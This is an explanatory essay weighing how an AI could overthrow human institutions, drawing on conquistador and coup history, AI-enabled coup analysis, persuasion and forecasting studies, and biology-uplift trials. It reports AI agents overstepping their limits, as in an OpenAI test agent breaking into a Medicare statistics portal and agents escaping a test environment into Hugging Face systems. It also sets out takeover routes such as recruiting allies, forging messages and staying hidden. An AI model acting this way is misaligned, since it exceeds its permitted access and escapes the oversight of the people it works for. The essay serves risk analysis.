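Adopting AI for ordinary work can make society easier for an AI to overthrow. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, warns in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand AI more power as it automates more of the economy and even helps decide whom to kill in war. For example, a hostile AI would have to break into an electricity grid run by engineers, but it would already have access if they had put it in charge of the grid. After some years, there may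 be no engineers left who know how to run the grid without it.

Robots could similarly bring AI closer to being able to defeat people without making it any more intelligent. As long as an AI depends on people to repair its data centres and make its chips, people have some bargaining power, even if the AI is much more capable than they are. Robots would reduce that dependence as they took over the work.

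Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Backup systems that work without AI, stocks of essential goods and faster repair of security flaws would all make it harder for an attack to succeed. If such measures raised the threshold half as fast as AI's abilities grew, AI would take twice as long to reach it as it would if the threshold stayed fixed. If growing dependence on AI lowered the threshold at that rate instead, AI would reach it in a third less time than if it stayed fixed.

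## Historical cases of small groups defeating larger powers

In the early 1500s, a few hundred Spaniards brought down empires of millions of people. Since 1950, army officers no cleverer than the people they replaced have overthrown more than 200 governments. These cases offer some evidence on whether an AI would have to be vastly superior to defeat human institutions.

### Three conquests

Kokotajlo (2020) argues that it would not. His essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, compares the three conquerors.

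| Conqueror | His own force | Opponent | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men at first, 13 horses, a few cannons | Aztec empire of several million people | Subject peoples resented Aztec rule; smallpox arrived partway through |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Civil war and plague already under way |
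| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | Local conflicts, but no plague or civil war |

Cortés won allies on his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, took the emperor hostage there and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city's people then inflicted heavy losses on his force and drove him out, but he organised a general uprising and captured the city in 1521. Pizarro told the Inca emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. Afonso seized ports from which Portugal could control trade, rather than trying to conquer whole empires.

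Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these victories but doesn't fully explain them. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He guesses that experience also helped the Europeans. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, so they knew how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise. He infers that an AI might need only a similar edge over its opponents, perhaps without any new weapons.

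### How modest was the advantage?

In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the winning army. Kokotajlo accepts this, and in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

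Historians give those allies a larger role. One reply to the talk cites Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on how mutually hostile peoples sought allies against one another, and especially against the strongest local power. On this view, Cortés and the Aztecs' enemies were using each other. According to the reply, the Spanish at first left most native power structures in place and took a very long time to gain direct control. The written record may also be biased toward the conquerors, who produced much of it. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner describes how they presented the conquest as a just war.

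Other critics give most of the credit to disease. In response, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that limit after reading three history books. In his account, smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had fled the city, and it killed Cortés's allies too. But the epidemic came before the final assault, and Pizarro arrived in the middle of a plague. Losing many leaders at once may also weaken a society more than the number of deaths would suggest, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. The limit therefore seems reasonable for Mexico and Peru.

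The technological gap in the Americas may also have been large. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had iron weapons, horses or guns, which the Old World had taken thousands of years to develop. Kokotajlo replies that the guns took two minutes to reload, that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping the Spaniards out several times.

Afonso is the best example of winning with a small advantage, since his enemies had gunpowder and he didn't benefit from an epidemic. But he had better ships, more support from home and a more limited goal than the others.

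Even a modest advantage can help a small force achieve a great deal if it keeps gaining allies. Cortés's army had to double about eight times to grow from 500 men to its final size. If each doubling depended on one success, and he had a 90% chance each time, he would have had a 43% chance of achieving all eight. At 70% each time, his chance would have been only 6%. A small difference in ability could therefore greatly change the odds of conquest.

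### What an AI would have in common with the conquerors

| What helped the conquerors | Counterpart for an AI |
|---|---|
| Local allies | People who follow an AI's advice or accept its help against their rivals |
| Existing divisions | Rivalry between countries, companies and political factions |
| Epidemics | No automatic counterpart, though an AI could wait for a crisis or cause one |
| Experience of conquest | None, though an AI could study history, and so could its opponents |
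| A homeland the enemy couldn't reach | None at first, because an AI runs in data centres that people can shut down |

The closest match between the conquistadors and AI is the use of local allies. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. This would require persuasion and useful advice but no robot army. The most important difference is probably that AI would lack a safe homeland, whereas the Aztecs could not attack Spain.

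Epidemics would also help an AI less than they helped the Spanish, as long as it needs people to keep its power stations running.

Competition could lead AIs to make a first attempt to take power before they are capable enough to succeed reliably. Cortés and Pizarro both fought other Spaniards during their conquests, and Kokotajlo expects that AIs could also succeed while competing with one another. *Cortes, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* argues that a group of AIs grows stronger by waiting but risks losing easily accessible resources to another group that moves first.

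### Why coups succeed

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied what makes military coups succeed in his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, using a database of attempts from 1950 to 2000 and detailed research on Ghana and the Soviet Union. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Singh thinks most officers want to avoid a civil war, so they support whichever side they expect the others to support. He rejects the common views that coups are battles, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among officers.

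A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer would lose L by ending up on the losing side, and thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding. Supporting the government costs the officer pL on average, while supporting the coup costs (1 − p)L plus d, the officer's reluctance to break the law. The officer joins if

p > ½ + d / (2L)

An officer with no such reluctance joins once the coup seems more likely than not to succeed. If d is half of L, the officer joins once the coup seems 75% likely to succeed. If d is greater than L, the officer never joins.

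Plotters therefore try to raise everyone's estimate of p by seizing radio stations and announcing that they have already won. Tom Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for anyone to object. If nobody does, each commander concludes that the others have agreed. A minority of the army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the government.

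In Moscow in August 1991, the coup plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who spread the story that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

Singh counted 471 coup attempts, of which 238 (51%) succeeded. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz compiled a newer data set for *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021) and separated officers who already belonged to the political elite from those who did not.

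| Leaders of the coup, 1950–2017 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

Singh's explanation is that senior officers can more easily convince others that the coup is certain to succeed. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, objects that they may just control more weapons and troops. On either explanation, position makes a large difference among people of roughly equal intelligence. An AI might have some of a general's advantages if it ran an army's communications, but without access to them it would be more like a junior officer with no troops.

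Expectations don't fully explain why coups succeed or fail. Orbach points to the February 1936 coup in Japan, which collapsed after the emperor, whom officers regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. An AI could forge messages on a scale no plotter has managed, but it would still have to silence everyone who could contradict it. People who expect forgeries might also stop believing any announcement.

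### Replacing the people a coup needs

Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need other people's cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to return power because so much of society refused to work with it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who refuse.

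Soldiers are the most extreme example. Davidson thinks American troops would be very unwilling to help a president seize power illegally, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Their d in the formula above is therefore high. Military robots would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them, and it might be legal to program them to obey only the president. Davidson tells Filan that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters, and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough.

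This scenario concerns people who use AI to take power, so it doesn't directly show what an AI could do alone. But according to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the plotters would have to trust their AI, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. If its aims differed from theirs, it could keep the power it had seized.

Replacing an army or a civil service is also much harder than imitating a general's voice, because the AI would have to do the work of soldiers or officials well, and somebody would have to build the robots. The argument is therefore strongest for a society that has already automated a great deal.

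### The missing failures

People remember Cortés partly because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest him, marched about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Afonso also failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only convenient cases. After studying Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from the same time, and quickly found Afonso. He also argues that the conquistadors had few chances to fail, because the Americas had only two such large empires. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that all three were just lucky, but a search for conquerors will mostly miss the expeditions that failed. When someone asked about failures, he guessed that 6 to 12 other parties had wandered around the Americas and that many had starved.

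Even leaving aside the failures, three cases are very few. If each small force had only a 37% chance of success in these circumstances, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time.

Research on coups handles this better because the data sets include failed attempts, but they leave out most of the plots officers considered and abandoned. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. The success rate of about one half therefore reflects how much risk they accept, not how weak governments are. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950. If half succeeded, a government had about a 2% chance of falling to a coup in a given year.

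An AI that could wait for a good opportunity would also choose when to act. The success rate of chosen attempts would be the more relevant figure, provided the AI judged its chances as well as army officers do.

A fair historical sample would include every known attempt by a small group to take over a much larger power, whether it succeeded or failed. It would record each group's numbers, technology and allies at the start of the attempt. It would also include cases where a group had a large advantage but no conquest followed. Japan in the 1850s, for example, was far behind the Western powers in technology but stayed independent and caught up. Nobody appears to have compiled such a sample for the argument about AI.

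### What this implies for the danger threshold

Coups show that people of ordinary ability can overthrow a government from the right position, so it is unsafe to assume that an AI would need far more than human intelligence to do it. But they don't show that human-level AI would be enough, because every successful plotter also had a rank and human colleagues. For an AI, the equivalent of rank is access to weapons, communications or people who will act for it, so the level of intelligence required falls as governments adopt AI.

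Most recorded coup attempts were also in fragile states. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, 22 of the 29 attempts since 2010 were in countries in the lowest tier of the United Nations' development index. Davidson likewise considers mature democracies robust against military coups, though less so against elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power, as happened in Venezuela.

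A coup also captures only one country. An AI that seized a small state would still face other countries' armies, while one that seized a nuclear superpower would be much harder to remove. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had the support of the superpower's most senior officers and still failed to take control.

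## Experiments and incidents that test the abilities a takeover would need

An AI has no rank or army, so to take power it would have to win people over, predict what its opponents would do, break into computers and perhaps threaten people with weapons. Researchers have tested some of these abilities in experiments. In 2026 AI agents also showed one of them in the real world by breaking into systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

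### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, their opinions moved about 9 points further toward the model's side than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

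Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added 1.6 points, so if training compute grows fourfold a year, scale alone would add about one point a year. The training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, about what three or four years of compute growth would add.

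Small developers can use such methods too. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and used it to choose replies from a model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A forecast of persuasive ability based on training compute would therefore leave out much of the possible improvement.

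Giving the models personal information about each person added less than half a point on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments in this way. Telling the models to use facts and evidence helped more, increasing the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

The extra facts were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Checking five of those claims at random would give an 83% chance of finding at least one error. But the errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more convincing.

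### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four later experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 points |
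| Professional fundraisers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters | Eight more hours, practising against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 points |

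None of the 275 people did better than the AI's average. The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI would probably lose much of this advantage in a meeting or an exchange of short messages, though it would still argue as well as a champion debater and could talk to many people at once.

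The AI also persuaded people to give more money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Donations are closer to real-world evidence than changes on an opinion scale, but the participants had signed up for a paid study and could lose at most £1.

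Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and outside a study, few people will spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with an unfamiliar AI. This matters less for an AI that people already consult, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, so the AI's errors might not put many of them off.

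Asking a guard to unlock a door, or an officer to ignore an order, is a much bigger request than any in these experiments. The experiments suggest that an AI could find some willing helpers among a very large number of people, but they are only weak evidence that it could persuade a particular official who has a lot to lose.

### Forecasting events

In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. A year earlier the best AI had come eighth, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). One man in Texas built the 2026 winner, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, so small developers can evidently compete as well.

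Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93% of the time, so this was effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

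Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Combining more bots didn't help either, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. This shows that adding more AIs doesn't guarantee better judgement, but not how well 274 copies of the best bot would do, because the bots came from many developers and varied in quality.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a separate benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it makes one reasonable objection, which is that if an AI relies on prediction-market prices, its forecasts will move with the market even when the market overreacts to news.

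Much of AI forecasters' success comes from how much they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. An AI planning against a government could use the same ability to read every public document the government produced.

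The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and nobody has had time to test AI forecasters properly over several years. Forecasting is also easier than strategy in one way, because the events in a contest don't change in response to the forecast. A government that discovered an AI's plan would act to defeat it, and the AI would then have to predict how people would behave once they knew its predictions. The contest results therefore weaken Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI's foresight over a few months, but hardly affect their argument about strategy over years.

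### Help with laboratory work

Models answer written questions about biology better than many experts do, but making a biological weapon also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could supply that skill. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters.

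Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI got further through most of the steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

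The trial was too small to rule out an important benefit. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

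The result may not hold for later models. The AI group struggled with one task largely because the models recommended wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer systems make fewer such mistakes. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, developers had about 27 times as much in December 2026 as when the trial ended 16 months earlier. People are also getting better at using AI, and machines can now do some laboratory work that used to need skilled hands. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

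But the participants also had an easier job than a real attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory, never had to obtain materials in secret, and did the tasks separately instead of carrying out a whole project. Better AI advice would not remove the obstacles that a real attacker would face in these areas.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models, and asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved files that were not meant for the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

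| Event | Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | September 19 | 92 |

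The government's systems never detected the intrusion. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of records of its agents' activity, then took another four weeks to tell anyone outside the company. It said the delay was due to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent*.

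Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and ordered an investigation that would also examine why the government had missed it.

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access to the portal. As far as anyone knows, the agent was not trying to gain power. It was looking for statistics and did not stop when it met a barrier. An attack that shut down hospitals would have attracted attention within hours, so the 92-day delay is a better guide to how long quiet preparations for a disaster could go unnoticed than to how long a government would take to notice the disaster itself.

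In another incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, agents left an isolated test environment and broke into live systems at the model-hosting site Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

### People who attack with AI

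People are still behind most AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen such attacks increase markedly since September 2026. AI makes them faster, cheaper and more persistent. But none of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC found that AI agents had no tools that gave them abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

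That is reassuring about how inventive AI attackers are, but less so about the defenders, because organisations had known about these weaknesses for years and left many of them open. In the year to August 2026, before the rise, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave detailed help with 337 of them, 80 of which were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The agency was helping with about one case a day, so it could soon be overwhelmed if AI increased serious attacks tenfold.

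The NCSC's warnings have become stronger. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) told all organisations that progress in frontier models changes the risks they face.

### Combining the abilities

A takeover would probably require one AI, or a group that cooperated reliably, to use all these abilities for months towards the same goal. Different systems produced these results, often with instructions or software made for one job. The winning forecaster did not have to persuade anyone, and the persuasive models did not have to hide from investigators. Even taken together, the results therefore don't show that AI already has most of what it needs for a takeover.

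A long campaign also gives opponents many chances to discover it. Suppose an AI needs 26 weeks and discovery at any point would end the attempt. If the chance of discovery is 1% a week, the AI has a 77% chance of staying hidden throughout. That falls to 26% at 5% a week and to 6% at 10% a week. The Medicare breach suggests the weekly risk can be low for a single quiet intrusion. Recruiting people, moving money and acquiring equipment would each add to that risk, and a single helper who became suspicious could expose the whole campaign.

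None of the experiments included an opponent who was trying to stop the AI and could learn from the AI's mistakes. METR's time horizons don't measure performance against such an opponent either, since nobody tries to stop the AI in METR's tasks. If a government notices what an AI is doing, people may have changed the passwords, shut down the servers and questioned the AI's helpers a week later.

On the other hand, testing abilities separately can make AI look weaker than it is. Hong and colleagues studied novices, but an AI that could persuade or pay a trained biologist to help wouldn't need to teach a novice. An AI that had broken into an organisation's email would know whom to approach and what they cared about, which might make it more persuasive than it was with strangers. The abilities also increasingly come from the same general models. Claude Opus 4.6, which raised the money for Save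 the Children, also did well on METR's software tasks. Nobody has demonstrated an AI with the judgement to coordinate such abilities over months, but that judgement could develop gradually or quite suddenly.

### Why the lack of a disaster proves little

No AI has tried to overthrow a government, as far as anyone knows. This could be because no AI is able to, because no capable AI has had a reason to try, or because one is waiting for a better chance.

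People who disagree about what AI would want can draw very different conclusions from the same year without a disaster. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that today's AI could cause a disaster. If they also think an AI able to cause one would have had a 10% chance of doing so in the past year, a year without a disaster should lower their estimate that AI is able only from 50% to 47%. If they think that chance would have been 90%, their estimate should fall to 9%.

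The lack of a disaster is better evidence about the danger of people misusing AI, because many criminals and hostile states are certainly trying to do harm. If the models available to them made it easy to cripple a country, somebody would probably have done it by now. But this applies only to models attackers can get, and the strongest ones stay inside a few companies, where far fewer people could misuse them.

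The list of known incidents is also always out of date. A count of break-ins by AI agents at the start of August 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach, which had happened six weeks earlier. And a year without serious incidents is evidence only about the models that existed then. If effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, developers will have about 40 times as much at the end of 2027 as in the middle of 2026.
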